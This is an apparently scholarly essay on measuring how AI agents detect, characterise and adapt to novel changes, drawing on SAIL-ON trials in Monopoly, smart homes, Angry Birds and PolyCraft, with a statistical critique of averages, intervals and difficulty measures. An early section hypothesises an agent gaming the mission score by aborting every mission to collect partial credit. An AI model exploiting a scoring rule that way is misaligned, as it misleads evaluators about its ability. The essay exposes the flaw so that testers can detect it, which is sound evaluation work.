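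For a quantity such as missile range, the tester can score an agent's estimate by the size of its error. The fighter-jet scenario uses ranges of 50, 55 and 60 km in its easy, medium and hard versions. If the three are equally common, always answering 55 km gives a mean error of 3.3 km, so an agent's mean error has to be lower than that before its estimates are evidence that it has characterised the novelty.

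A planner can use a prediction more directly than a label. But an agent may correctly predict that missiles reach 60 km and still be unable to find a safe route.

### Inferring characterisation from the mission's outcome

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* infers characterisation from the mission score of 1, 0.5 or 0, without asking the agent anything. It treats a win as showing that the agent characterised the novelty, and an abort as showing that the agent understood enough to justify aborting. If the agent fails, the paper counts the novelty as not characterised.

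The rule rewards an agent for aborting missions. An agent that aborts every mission scores 0.5, while one that wins 40% of its missions and fails the rest scores 0.4. The agent that always aborts also gets credit each time for accurate characterisation, even though it has learned nothing about the missiles. Missions without novelty would reveal this strategy, since the agent would score 0.5 on those too, while a capable agent should score close to 1.

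A win doesn't prove that the agent understood the change either. An agent that always keeps its jet far from missile sites may succeed without noticing that the missiles' range has increased. The score is a reasonable measure of how useful the agent was on the mission, but finding out what it understood requires a separate question about the missiles.

### Whether the agent uses its characterisation

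Coltrane's Monopoly results allow a rough check on whether correct labels lead to better play. Loyall and colleagues ran 100 games per novelty with detection switched off and another 100 with it on.

| Novelty | F1 for type | Wins, detection off | Wins, detection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boardwalk and Park Place swap positions | 1.00 | 45 | 40 |
| Higher taxes | 1.00 | 40 | 41 |
| Virginia Avenue's rent × 10 | 1.00 | 45 | 48 |
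| Railroad prices × 4.5 | 1.00 | 50 | 54 |
| Three properties change colour | 1.00 | 39 | 45 |
| Higher rents on Indiana Avenue | 1.00 | 34 | 45 |
| Boardwalk covers ten spaces | 1.00 | 39 | 61 |
| Red properties: price × 0.25, rent × 10 | 0.95 | 43 | 64 |
| Changed dice probabilities | 0.89 | 52 | 50 |
| One die | 0.67 | 52 | 59 |
| Higher street-repair charges | 0.00 | 45 | 38 |

Overall, wins rose from 484 to 545 in 1,100 games, so novelty handling helped. But 43 of the 61 extra wins came from two novelties, the longer Boardwalk and the cheap red properties with high rents. Only these two results were individually statistically significant. Among the seven novelties with a perfect type score, the change in wins ranged from −5 to +22. Coltrane never detected the charges in the last row, yet it won seven fewer games with detection on, which gives an idea of the noise.

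Coltrane may have used a perfect label and still gained nothing, because swapping two neighbouring properties hardly changes good strategy. The experiment also can't separate the value of characterisation from that of detection, because switching detection off disables both. Across the programme, Holder and colleagues found that the ability to characterise novelty didn't significantly improve agents' adaptation.

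To show where an agent's difficulty lies, the tester could add a third condition after system detection and given detection. In this condition, *given characterisation*, the agent receives a correct description of the change at onset, in a form that its planner can use. Suppose the agent that won 22 of 40 games with the red light wins 28 with a full description. Of the 10 wins it was still losing with perfect detection, it lost 6 because it did not know what had changed. It lost the other 4 because it failed to act on that knowledge, or because no agent could have won them.

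The tester could also give the agent a false description in some trials. If the agent plays just as well as it does with the true one, even though the novelty calls for a different strategy, it isn't using the description.

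## Averaging scores over novelties of unequal difficulty

Evaluators usually test an agent on many novelties and publish one average. If an agent detects one novelty within a day and almost never notices another, that average depends mainly on which novelties they included. This is easy to see in the smart-home evaluation by Holder and colleagues, which reports every score separately for each type of novelty.

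### The smart-home trials

The agent under test, OTACON, uses motion, door, light and temperature sensors to recognise 11 activities, such as cooking or sleeping. The data derive from four real homes. To get enough days for the 200-day trials, the testers used SynSys, which learns a model of a home's sensor data and generates realistic data from it. The trials cover eight types of novelty, one for each level of the novelty hierarchy. Each type has three difficulty levels with 30 trials per level, for a total of 720 trials.

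| Type | What changes | Easy, medium, hard | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | More sensors become active | 5, 10, 30 sensors | 3 |
| 2. Agents | The inhabitant's routine jumps ahead in time | 30–60, 120–150, 260–300 days | 4 |
| 3. Actions | Another inhabitant's data mixes in | 25%, 50%, 100% of data | 1, 2 |
| 4. Relations | All sensors in one room go dead | Study, living room, bedroom | 3 |
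| 5. Interactions | Visitors arrive | 1, 2, 3 visitors | 1, 2 |
| 6. Rules | Cold makes motion sensors fire at random | 5%, 10%, 15% chance | 2 |
| 7. Goals | The inhabitant pretends to go out | 6, 12, 18 times a day | 3 |
| 8. Events | Daily activities speed up | 2, 5, 10 times faster | 3 |

OTACON detects change through *surprisal*, a measure of how unlikely an observation is. Before the trial, it fits a probability model to normal data, and for each new record x it calculates −ln p(x). A record with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.3, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. A single odd record is weak evidence of change, because normal behavior includes rare events such as cooking at midnight. OTACON therefore passes the surprisals to a change-point detector, which checks for a lasting shift in their distribution and estimates when it began. It also monitors the classifier's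 labels and accuracy. After detecting a change that has lowered accuracy, it starts replacing its old training data with data from after the estimated onset, and retrains the classifier at intervals.

### What one average hides

The last row of this table gives the plain average over the eight types.

| Type | Correctly detected | False alarms | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More sensors | 17% | 0% | 103.0 |
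| 2. Shifted routine | 94% | 3% | 13.5 |
| 3. Other inhabitant | 90% | 2% | 6.5 |
| 4. Dead sensors | 17% | 1% | 95.2 |
| 5. Visitors | 91% | 9% | 0.9 |
| 6. Cold | 57% | 11% | 36.5 |
| 7. Pretended outings | 87% | 0% | 18.7 |
| 8. Faster days | 22% | 0% | 48.2 |
| Average | 59% | 3% | 40.3 |

OTACON's average share of correct detections was 59%, but its result was close to that for only one type of novelty, the cold. It detected four of the other types in 87% to 94% of trials and three in 17% to 22%.

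The average delay depends on what is averaged. Averaging the eight means gives 40 days, but averaging over the 427 correctly detected trials gives 21, because the types with long delays contribute few detections. Both averages are legitimate, so a report that gives only a "mean delay" leaves the reader to guess which one it is.

The recovery scores add another complication. The last column below is not from the study. It estimates the baseline agent's accuracy after onset as a percentage of its normal accuracy, using the same rough conversion as for the Angry Birds results.

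| Type | NRP, first 20 days | NRP, overall | PTI, first 20 days | PTI, overall | PTI, last 20 days | Baseline's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. More sensors | 1.032 | 1.037 | 0.505 | 0.506 | 0.506 | 101% |
| 2. Shifted routine | 0.823 | 0.938 | 0.512 | 0.534 | 0.543 | 82% |
| 3. Other inhabitant | 0.787 | 1.177 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.615 | 82% |
| 4. Dead sensors | 1.041 | 1.045 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0.509 | 102% |
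| 5. Visitors | 0.809 | 0.915 | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.608 | 60% |
| 6. Cold | 0.982 | 1.158 | 0.499 | 0.525 | 0.540 | 105% |
| 7. Pretended outings | 0.911 | 1.108 | 0.507 | 0.539 | 0.556 | 95% |
| 8. Faster days | 1.026 | 1.058 | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.517 | 100% |
| Average | 0.926 | 1.055 | 0.517 | 0.540 | 0.549 | 91% |

OTACON stayed below the baseline's normal accuracy with visitors and with a shifted routine, so its average NRP of 1.055 does not mean that it coped with every novelty. Of all the novelty types, it scored lowest on visitors by overall NRP but highest by overall PTI. Visitors reduced the baseline's accuracy by about 40%, and OTACON recovered much, but not all, of that loss.

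Extra sensors, dead sensors and faster days barely lower the baseline's performance. OTACON rarely detected these three types, but missing them did little harm. Its share of correct detections averages 84% over the other five types. The overall figure of 59% combines five types that OTACON mostly detects with three that it mostly misses, so a different mix would give a different figure. In a home where nine changes out of ten were harmless, the same agent would score about 25%.

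### Larger changes are easier to detect and harder to adapt to

One remedy would be to sort the novelties by difficulty and average the scores within each group. But novelties that are harder to adapt to are often easier to detect. Holder and colleagues, who set their three difficulty levels by how hard it is to adapt, attribute this tendency to harder novelties changing performance more.

They don't publish detection scores by level, but the differences between novelty types fit the claim. Visitors lowered the baseline's accuracy the most, and OTACON detected them after 0.9 days on average. The two types that left the baseline with 82% of its accuracy took 6.5 and 13.5 days to detect, the pretended outings took 18.7, and the three harmless types took 48 or more. The cold is the exception, because it took 36.5 days to detect although the baseline seems to have lost no accuracy overall.

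Even the difficulty of adapting to a novelty depends on whether it is measured by the drop in accuracy or by recovery time. In the hard version, the inhabitant pretended to go out more often. Accuracy fell further at first, as the testers expected, but recovered in fewer days. Holder and colleagues suggest that the extra false outings gave the classifier more examples to learn from.

The easy, medium and hard labels are inconsistent. For faster days, the study's table lists speeds of 2, 5 and 10 times normal, but its text gives day lengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of normal, or speeds of about 1.1, 2 and 10 times. Doubling the speed is therefore easy in the table but medium in the text. The programme's use of the labels also changed. Doctor and colleagues at first described them as covering both detection and accommodation, but their fuller account, *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity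 Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023), applies them only to accommodation.

Difficulty also depends on the agent. The smart-home study compared OTACON with IncKS, a standard drift test that checks whether recent values of each data feature differ from earlier ones. The testers tuned IncKS to declare novelty once 60% of the features had changed. It correctly detected the cold in 90% of trials, its best result on any type, compared with 57% for OTACON. It also had slightly fewer false alarms on the cold and a shorter delay. Cold affects every motion sensor in the home, which probably suits a test that counts changed features. Cold was OTACON's hardest harmful novelty, by the study's grouping, but the much simpler IncKS handled it well, even though the study judged OTACON superior overall.

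### Predicting difficulty before the test

A measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the agent would let testers balance their novelties in advance. *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction* (Nikonova, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposed one for Angry Birds. It compares the sequences of shots that win a level before a novelty with those that win after it. Fifty agents that play at random try 100 levels with and without the novelty, and the winning sequences they find are used in place of the full set.

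For solutions of a single length, the distance is

- D = (solutions before − solutions after + sum of shifts) / larger of the two counts

A shift measures, from 0 to 1, how much a new solution differs from the old one it is matched with. Suppose random play finds 10 winning shots before the novelty and 4 after it, and each of the 4 has a shift of 0.1. Then D = (10 − 4 + 0.4) / 10 = 0.64. If the novelty instead raises the number of winning shots from 4 to 10, with the same shifts, D is −0.56. Nikonova and colleagues call a novelty easy if D is 0 or less, medium up to 0.3 and hard above that.

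They then ran agents built to handle novelty on 12 novelties, with more than 1,000 levels for each.

| Predicted difficulty | Distance | Change in pass rate for each novelty (%) | Average pass rate after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.16 to −0.03 | +20, −5, −7, −13 | 39% |
| Medium | 0.22 to 0.29 | −2, −7, −9, −17, −19 | 39% |
| Hard | 0.43 to 0.76 | −10, −13, −35 | 22% |

The table shows that the method identifies extreme cases but predicts little about the other novelties. This is weaker support than Nikonova and colleagues need to conclude that it predicted difficulty with high accuracy. The correlation between distance and change in pass rate is −0.70, but this is mostly due to two novelties, the one with the largest drop and the only one with a gain. Without them the correlation is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten novelties.

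Its formula also gives more weight to removing winning shots than to shifting them. If a novelty leaves the number of winning shots unchanged but shifts every one by 0.25, D is 0.25, or medium, even if no old shot still works. The method also works only if random play sometimes wins, which would hardly ever happen in PolyCraft. For the simplified task of walking to a tree and chopping it down in 13 actions, Doctor and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 2 × 10^18 succeeds.

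Doctor and colleagues measure the complexity of whole domains, which they distinguish from the difficulty of a particular novelty. They use three kinds of measure: *dimensionality*, the size of the space of possibilities; *sparsity*, the rarity of successful strategies; and *diversity*, the variety of information the agent must handle. The base-10 logarithm of the number of states is 3 for tic-tac-toe, 6 for CartPole, 24 for a three-dimensional CartPole and 60 for the pogo-stick task in PolyCraft. The order is plausible, but the numbers for continuous domains depend on rounding. CartPole scores 6 if the cart's position and the pole's angle each have 100 possible values, and 8 if they each have 1,000.

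To test whether such measures respond to a novelty, one of their experiments raised gravity in CartPole from 9.8 to 250 m/s², a change that had roughly halved a standard learning agent's performance in earlier experiments. The estimated share of action sequences that succeed fell only from 0.117 to 0.112. In the three-dimensional version of CartPole, the estimated share was 0.054. Because the measure barely changed under a novelty that roughly halved performance, it can't be used to rank novelties by difficulty.

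Another of their measures, the smallest number of layers that a neural network needs to balance the pole, does rise with gravity. But finding that number means training many agents, and the result may not hold for other kinds of agent. Holder and colleagues, looking back on the whole SAIL-ON programme, concluded that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty in advance.

Testers can still measure difficulty after the fact, using a reference agent. Singh and colleagues did this for their terminal tasks by dividing the drop in a weak model's success rate by its original success rate, and they used the result to balance their test sets. The baseline's accuracy in the smart-home table can serve the same purpose. These measurements show only how hard each novelty was for one particular agent, but that is enough to separate harmless changes from damaging ones.

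### Why 900 trials may be worth only 35

Unequal difficulty also makes averages less certain than you would expect from the number of trials. If an agent detects visitors in one trial, it will probably detect them in the next, so the second trial adds little information about how the agent handles novelty in general.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with the *design effect*. Suppose each result has variance σ², and any two results for the same novelty have a correlation of ρ. The mean of m results for that novelty then has the variance

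- σ² / m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which is 1 for independent trials. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

The Angry Birds study by Pinto and colleagues ran 50 trials for each of 18 novelties, or 900 trials per agent. If ρ, the correlation between trials of the same novelty, is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, and the effective sample size is 900 / 25.5 ≈ 35 trials. If ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 153.

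A correlation of 0.5 between trials of the same novelty type is realistic. OTACON's shares of correct detections by type imply a correlation of about 0.49, although an estimate from eight types is imprecise. At that correlation, OTACON's 720 trials give about as much information as 16 independent trials.

More trials of the same novelties hardly help, because the equivalent number can't exceed the number of novelties divided by ρ. More novelties help a great deal. With ρ at 0.5:

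| Novelties | Trials of each | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10 | 180 | 33 |
| 18 | 50 | 900 | 35 |
| 18 | 500 | 9,000 | 36 |
| 36 | 25 | 900 | 69 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 | 164 |

Results can cluster by something other than the novelty. IncKS had very different false alarm rates across the eight novelty types, even though a false alarm happens before the novelty begins. Grouping the types by home explains these differences.

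| Home | Novelty types | IncKS trials with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3, 5, 6 | 11%, 14%, 9% |
| 3 | 1, 4, 7, 8 | 78%, 63%, 72%, 71% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |

The false-alarm rate depends almost entirely on the home, so for this score the evaluation is closer to a sample of four homes than to one of 720 trials. This also makes novelty types harder to compare, because the shifted routine occurs only in home 4 and the cold only in home 2.

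### Resampling novelties as well as trials

A tester can calculate an interval that allows for clustering by *bootstrapping*, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and observing how much the average varies. Drawing individual trials from one pool would ignore the clusters. The tester should instead draw in two stages:

1. From the k novelties in the test, draw k at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
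2. For each novelty drawn, draw as many trials as it had, again with replacement. If the trials have fixed difficulty levels, draw within each level.
3. Calculate the score exactly as in the main report.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

OTACON's share of correct detections was 59%, with an interval of 56% to 63% if we treat all 720 trials as independent. Resampling the novelty types as well as the trials widens the interval to roughly 36% to 82%, and even this tends to be too narrow with as few as eight novelties. A t-interval calculated from the eight novelties' individual shares runs from 29% to 89%.

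The narrow interval is the right one if the tester wants to know how OTACON would do in new trials of the same eight types in the same homes, because the types are then fixed and only the trials should vary. Resampling novelties is appropriate when the conclusion is about novelties of these general kinds, and it assumes that the tested ones are a fair sample of them.

To compare two agents, the tester should draw the same novelties for both and calculate the difference in their scores on each one, because some novelties are hard for every agent. OTACON's average share of correct detections is 10 points higher than IncKS's. The standard error of that lead is 14 points when calculated from the differences by novelty type, so the lead could easily be due to the choice of novelties. With 720 independent trials per agent, the standard error would be only 3 points or less. OTACON also has far fewer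 false alarms (3% against 51%), but nearly all of that advantage comes from homes 3 and 4.

The same correction applies to language-model agents. Singh and colleagues ran each model five times on each of 140 pairs of normal and altered tasks in one benchmark. If runs of the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the 700 runs are equivalent to about 233 independent runs. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the normal tasks (94.5% to 92.7%) but much lower on the altered ones (61.9% to 74.7%). The first gap is smaller than its standard error of about 2 points, while the second is three times its standard error of about 4. The evidence better supports two models that were level until the environment changed than the reversal in ranking that the paper describes. In the paper's other example, GPT-OSS-120B and Grok-4.20 switch ranks with gaps of 6 to 7 points, both less than two standard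 errors.

### One design in several domains

SAIL-ON required each agent design to work in several domains, so evaluators may also want to average scores over domains. One such design is HYDRA, from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes versions of it for a three-dimensional CartPole, Angry Birds and the pogo-stick task in PolyCraft. HYDRA plans with an explicit model of its world, written as separate rules for things such as a bird's flight or a collision. When events differ from the model's predictions, HYDRA searches for a change to the model that would explain the difference.

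Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts after few interactions to certain types of novelty. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, likewise claim very fast adaptation for only one class of novelties. This restriction matters when comparing domains because, although HYDRA uses the same method in every domain, people write a new model for each one, and HYDRA can most easily repair what that model already represents. A lower score in PolyCraft than in CartPole could mean that PolyCraft is harder, that its novelties fell outside the model, or that the model was less complete.

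Even within one domain, the choice of tasks can change the comparison. *Heuristic Search For Physics-Based Problems* (2023) found that, in Angry Birds without novelty, all the versions of HYDRA it tested beat three other agents on simple levels and lost to them on complex ones. Two of those agents, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, were also part of the baseline that Pinto and colleagues used. Against such a baseline, HYDRA would tend to have a higher NRP on simple levels than on complex ones, whether or not it adapted.

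Similar scores in two domains don't show similar ability either. Coltrane detected nearly the same share of unfamiliar novelties in Monopoly and PolyCraft, and its success rates after onset were 52% in Monopoly and 34% in PolyCraft. The 34% may well be the greater achievement, because an average Monopoly player wins about 25% of the time, while an agent that acts at random in PolyCraft would practically never make a pogo stick.

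Singh and colleagues' results show that a comparison between models can reverse depending on whether the drop in success rate is measured in points or as a share of the starting rate. On Terminal-Bench 2, their hardest benchmark, novelty lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 14.7 points from 28.0%, and GPT-5.4-mini's by 29.3 points from 75.9%. GPT-OSS-120B appears to have adapted better if the drop is measured in points, but it lost more than half of its successes, while GPT-5.4-mini lost 39%.

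Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, object that multi-domain benchmarks often weight domains evenly or subjectively, which encourages developers to target the tests that raise the score most. They propose placing each domain in a geometric space according to its complexity and its similarity to the others. The agent's performance in each domain scales the resulting shape, and the agent's score is the shape's volume, so a near-copy of an existing domain adds little. They measure a domain's complexity by the size of the smallest agents that can reach each level of performance. Nobody can compute that size exactly, and the approximations depend on which family of agents the tester chooses. They have tried the method on simple domains and leave larger ones to future work.

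Until testers have validated such weights, they can report which agent did better in each domain, and by how much, instead of averaging raw scores across domains. But leading in a few domains is weak evidence that an agent is better in general. If two agents are equally good overall and each is equally likely to lead in any domain, one of them will lead in every domain one time in four when there are three domains, and one time in 32 when there are six.

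## What the scores can and cannot certify about robustness

Suppose an agent passes all 50 trials with one novelty, with no false alarms, no misses and a full recovery each time. The strongest claim this record supports is that this version of the agent, at this alarm threshold, fails on novelties drawn from this generator less often than some calculable limit. Someone deciding whether to use the agent usually also wants to know whether it will cope with untested changes. Each step towards that broader claim requires an assumption that can't be checked from the scores.

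### The margin of error on a perfect record

An agent with a true failure rate p passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate that brings this probability down to 5%:

- upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent passes all 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 5.8%. An agent that fails one trial in 17 on average still has about a 5% chance of passing all 50.

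That limit covers only further trials of the same novelty. To draw conclusions about new novelties, the tester has to count novelties instead of trials, because trials of one novelty tend to succeed or fail together. Pinto and colleagues used 18 novelties in Angry Birds. An agent that handled all 18 could still fail on up to 15.3% of new novelties, even after thousands of trials with each one it handled.

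| Novelties handled without a failure | Upper limit on the share of new novelties that defeat the agent |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% |
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The Monopoly team's whole library held only about 45 to 50 novelties, so a 1% limit is far beyond what these evaluations could establish.

The formula also assumes that the tester didn't pick the agent because of its record. SAIL-ON had ten agent teams. If all ten agents had a true failure rate of 5.8%, each would have a 5% chance of passing 50 trials without a failure, and the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%. For the best of ten agents, a safer upper limit on the failure rate after 50 perfect trials is 10.1%. If the developers later retrain the agent or change its threshold, they need new trials or a good reason to think the change doesn't matter.

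### Nobody can draw a sample from "any novelty"

The 15.3% applies only to other novelties from the same population as the 18. A library or a generator defines such a population, but "any novelty" does not, because nobody can list all the possible changes or say how likely each one is.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* that any procedure for generating novelties must be incomplete, because the worlds it can produce form a closed world of their own. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, makes the same distinction between the universe a designer knows and a larger, presumably unbounded universe of other possibilities. One of his examples is a program that identified 54 kinds of freshwater insect from photographs. There are about 1,200 species in the United States and 76,000 worldwide, so a tester could in principle sample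 from a list of species. But samples from streams also contain leaves and trash, and there is no list of those.

Even when everyone agrees on the kind of change, a failure rate depends on the probabilities that evaluators choose for it. For the fighter-jet scenario, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* proposes drawing the missiles' range from normal distributions with means of 50, 55 and 60 km and standard deviations of 2, 2.5 and 3 km for easy, medium and hard trials. An agent that copes with any range up to 60 km and with nothing beyond would fail in almost none of the easy trials, 2% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each rate is correct for its own distribution, but the actual failure rate against longer-range missiles would depend on which missiles the enemy acquires.

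Economists use the term *Knightian uncertainty* for situations in which the possible outcomes have no known probabilities. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, claim that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a future that is unknown in this qualitative way.

An opponent who chooses changes deliberately can make an agent fail more often than random changes would. If 15% of possible changes defeat an agent, random changes defeat it 15% of the time, but an opponent who finds one of those changes can use it every time. Holder and colleagues cite attacks on strong Go programs, which lose to a particular cyclic strategy, and warn that adversaries can now use AI to search for such weaknesses. A failure rate averaged over random novelties is a poor estimate of how often an agent will fail against an opponent who searches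 this way.

### Changes that no detector can recognise

Some changes are hard or impossible to detect however good the agent is. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software that tries to identify AI-written text, describes a general limit that applies here too:

- hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D

D is the *total variation distance* between what the detector observes before and after the change. A detector declares novelty when what it observes falls in a certain set. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of that set before the change, and its hit rate is the probability of the same set afterwards. D is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets, so no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than D.

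In the earlier example of a novelty that lowers an agent's win rate from 80% to 70%, D is 0.1 for a single game and 0.54 for a run of 40 games. A detector that uses only wins and losses, and raises false alarms in 5% of normal 40-game runs, can therefore recognise at most 59% of such drops. In practice it recognises fewer. A rule that declares novelty after 13 or more losses has a false-alarm rate of 4% and a hit rate of 42%. Even this hit rate is optimistic, because it assumes that the 40 games are either all normal or all altered. In a novelty trial, the detector must also find the onset. Richer observations than wins and losses can make D much larger.

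More games help only if altered games look at least slightly different. When D is zero, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, so detection is guesswork. This may be true for the fighter jet if the only change is that missiles reach 60 km instead of 50. Every observation stays the same until a missile flies further than expected, and the first one to do so may hit the jet.

A detector can also have this problem because it discards most of what it observes. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that if a test depends on one statistic, and different situations can produce the same value of it, then some changes to the world leave the statistic unchanged. For those changes, the test's hit rate is no better than its false-alarm rate. *NovPhy*'s detectors, which compare pass rates, can't detect a change that leaves the pass rate the same, even one as large as a reversal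 of gravity.

Boult and colleagues provide a vocabulary for these cases. They call a state of the world a *world novelty* if it differs by more than a set threshold from every state the agent has experienced. An *observation novelty* meets the same test applied only to the agent's sensor data. An *agent novelty* is an observation that the agent can't match to any situation it knows. The table's last column, which is not theirs, shows how SAIL-ON's rules would score each case in a trial without an earlier false alarm.

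| In the world | In the observations | To the agent | Name | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | Novel | Novel | Unanimous | Correct detection |
| Novel | Novel | Familiar | Ignored | Miss |
| Novel | Familiar | Familiar | Imperceptible and ignored | Miss |
| Novel | Familiar | Novel | Imperceptible | Correct detection |
| Familiar | Either | Novel | Faux | False alarm |

A missed novelty gets the same score whether or not it changed the agent's observations, although a better agent could avoid the miss only if they had changed. An agent that declares an imperceptible novelty has made a lucky guess but gets credit for a correct detection. In a *faux* novelty, the observations are unusual but the world is the same, as when a transmission glitch alters a scene the agent has viewed before. An agent that reports this as novelty is right that its input is unusual, but the report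 is scored as a false alarm.

The theory separates novelty from its effect on performance, and calls a novelty *managed* if it hardly affects performance. (The military team uses *nuisance novelty* for any harmless change, but here the term means only that the cost judged from the full state of the world disagrees with the cost judged from the observations.) In CartPole, Boult and colleagues tested a controller that looks one step ahead and never adapts. Reasonable changes to gravity or to the strength of a push didn't lower its performance, but a sideways force on the cart did. If a generator varied only gravity and push strength, this controller would have a perfect recovery record even though it can't adapt.

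### Limits on learning to recognise the unfamiliar

An agent might detect novelty by learning what is normal and recognising anything else. Computer scientists study this as *out-of-distribution detection*, in which a program learns only from familiar inputs and must then identify inputs from a different source. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to do this for every possible kind of unfamiliar input if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. Even without overlap, the task is learnable for fully connected neural networks, a standard design, only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

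Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They show that the task becomes learnable if, for example, a minimum distance separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The number of examples needed has a fixed upper bound if the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size, but otherwise it may not. They suggest that detectors may work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind.

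Nobody can verify the minimum distance for a change that hasn't happened yet. A novelty designed to be noticeable, such as inverted gravity, may satisfy this condition even if the changes an agent meets in use don't. However, these theorems are about judging single inputs, and a novelty-aware agent can gather evidence over many games, so the theorems don't prove that it must fail. They are a good reason to reject the claim that an agent "detects anything unfamiliar" unless the claim comes with conditions.

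Detection can fail when these conditions don't hold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used its internal features to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because its training had never required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Similarly, Dietterich points out that a classifier that flags images for activating few familiar features would accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, since all the usual elephant features are there.

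In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) tested one general-purpose monitor on five tasks. AI agents wrote programs for the tasks, and the researchers then changed the environments so that many of the programs failed. The monitor checked the programs' records for unusual values. The researchers fixed its rules on the video game Seaquest and applied them unchanged to the other tasks. The monitor missed 5% of the failures in Seaquest, 18% in the game Kangaroo and none in a simulated web service. But it missed 61% in AppWorld, where programs compile reports from several applications, and in the survival game Craftax it raised an alarm on 68% of days when nothing had changed. A tester who had seen only the first three results might have concluded that the monitor was domain-independent.

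### Harm that later recovery doesn't undo

Recovery scores treat an early failure as lost points that the agent can partly make up for by playing well later. Some failures outside a simulator are permanent. If each altered episode carries a probability h of irreversible harm, and the danger lasts for d episodes, then

- total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^d

With h = 5%, the risk grows quickly:

| Episodes of exposure | Risk of irreversible harm |
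|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 40 | 87.1% |

An agent that declares novelty after four episodes and then plays perfectly gets an excellent recovery score, but there is an 18.5% chance that it has already caused the harm. If the episode in which it detects the change is also dangerous, the agent is exposed to the danger for five episodes and the risk rises to 22.6%. Both figures are correct only if the danger ends when the agent declares novelty, which requires a safe alternative such as aborting the mission.

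SAIL-ON's mean detection delay can hide most of an agent's risk because it leaves out trials in which the agent misses the novelty. Suppose an agent detects the novelty after four episodes in 80% of trials and misses it in the rest, and each altered episode before detection has an independent 5% chance of causing a failure. With 40 altered episodes per trial, the chance of at least one failure is 18.5% when the agent detects the novelty and 87.1% when it misses it. The total risk is 0.8 × 18.5% + 0.2 × 87.1% = 32%, and more than half of that comes from the missed trials.

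An operator can also run the calculation backwards to find an acceptable delay. An operator who accepts a total risk of 1% can allow about ten episodes if h is 0.1%. If h is 5%, no delay is short enough, so the agent has to be safe in the first altered episode, before it has learned anything from the change.

Irreversible losses can be easy to miss in a simulator. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* describes an agent that doesn't recognise that missiles now have a longer range and keeps sending fighter jets, which the missiles destroy. In the simulation, the next battle begins with a new jet. A tester who cares about such losses should count them separately, for instance as the share of trials with at least one irreversible loss before the agent declares novelty.

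### What developers and models know beforehand

The firewall kept the novelties from developers, but they could still guess what those would be. The smart-home agent's developers, for example, tuned it on mock novelties of their own. This is legitimate, but the agent's score then depends partly on how well the guesses matched the test. If an agent detects 90% of changes that resemble the mock novelties and 30% of other changes, it scores 72% on a test where 70% of the changes resemble them. In a setting where only 20% do, the same agent detects 42% of changes.

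Tuning a detector on one kind of novelty can make it worse at detecting other kinds. Li and colleagues selected the 32 combinations of image features that best detected one set of unfamiliar pictures. Detection improved on that set but became significantly worse on two others. Dietterich calls this general pattern "robust yet fragile". Engineers who optimise a system against known hazards, while saving weight or cost, tend to leave it vulnerable to some hazard they don't know about.

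A test can also stop being new because a language model has trained on it. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that test sets from prominent benchmarks often leak into training data, either directly or as close paraphrases. *NovPhy*'s eight novelties, such as wood becoming magnetic, are all described in a published paper. Since novelty is relative to an agent's assumptions, they may no longer be novel to a model trained on that paper. The trial then tests recall, or at best the ability to choose among known changes. Keeping the generators secret protects against this for longer, though the novelty hierarchy is public.

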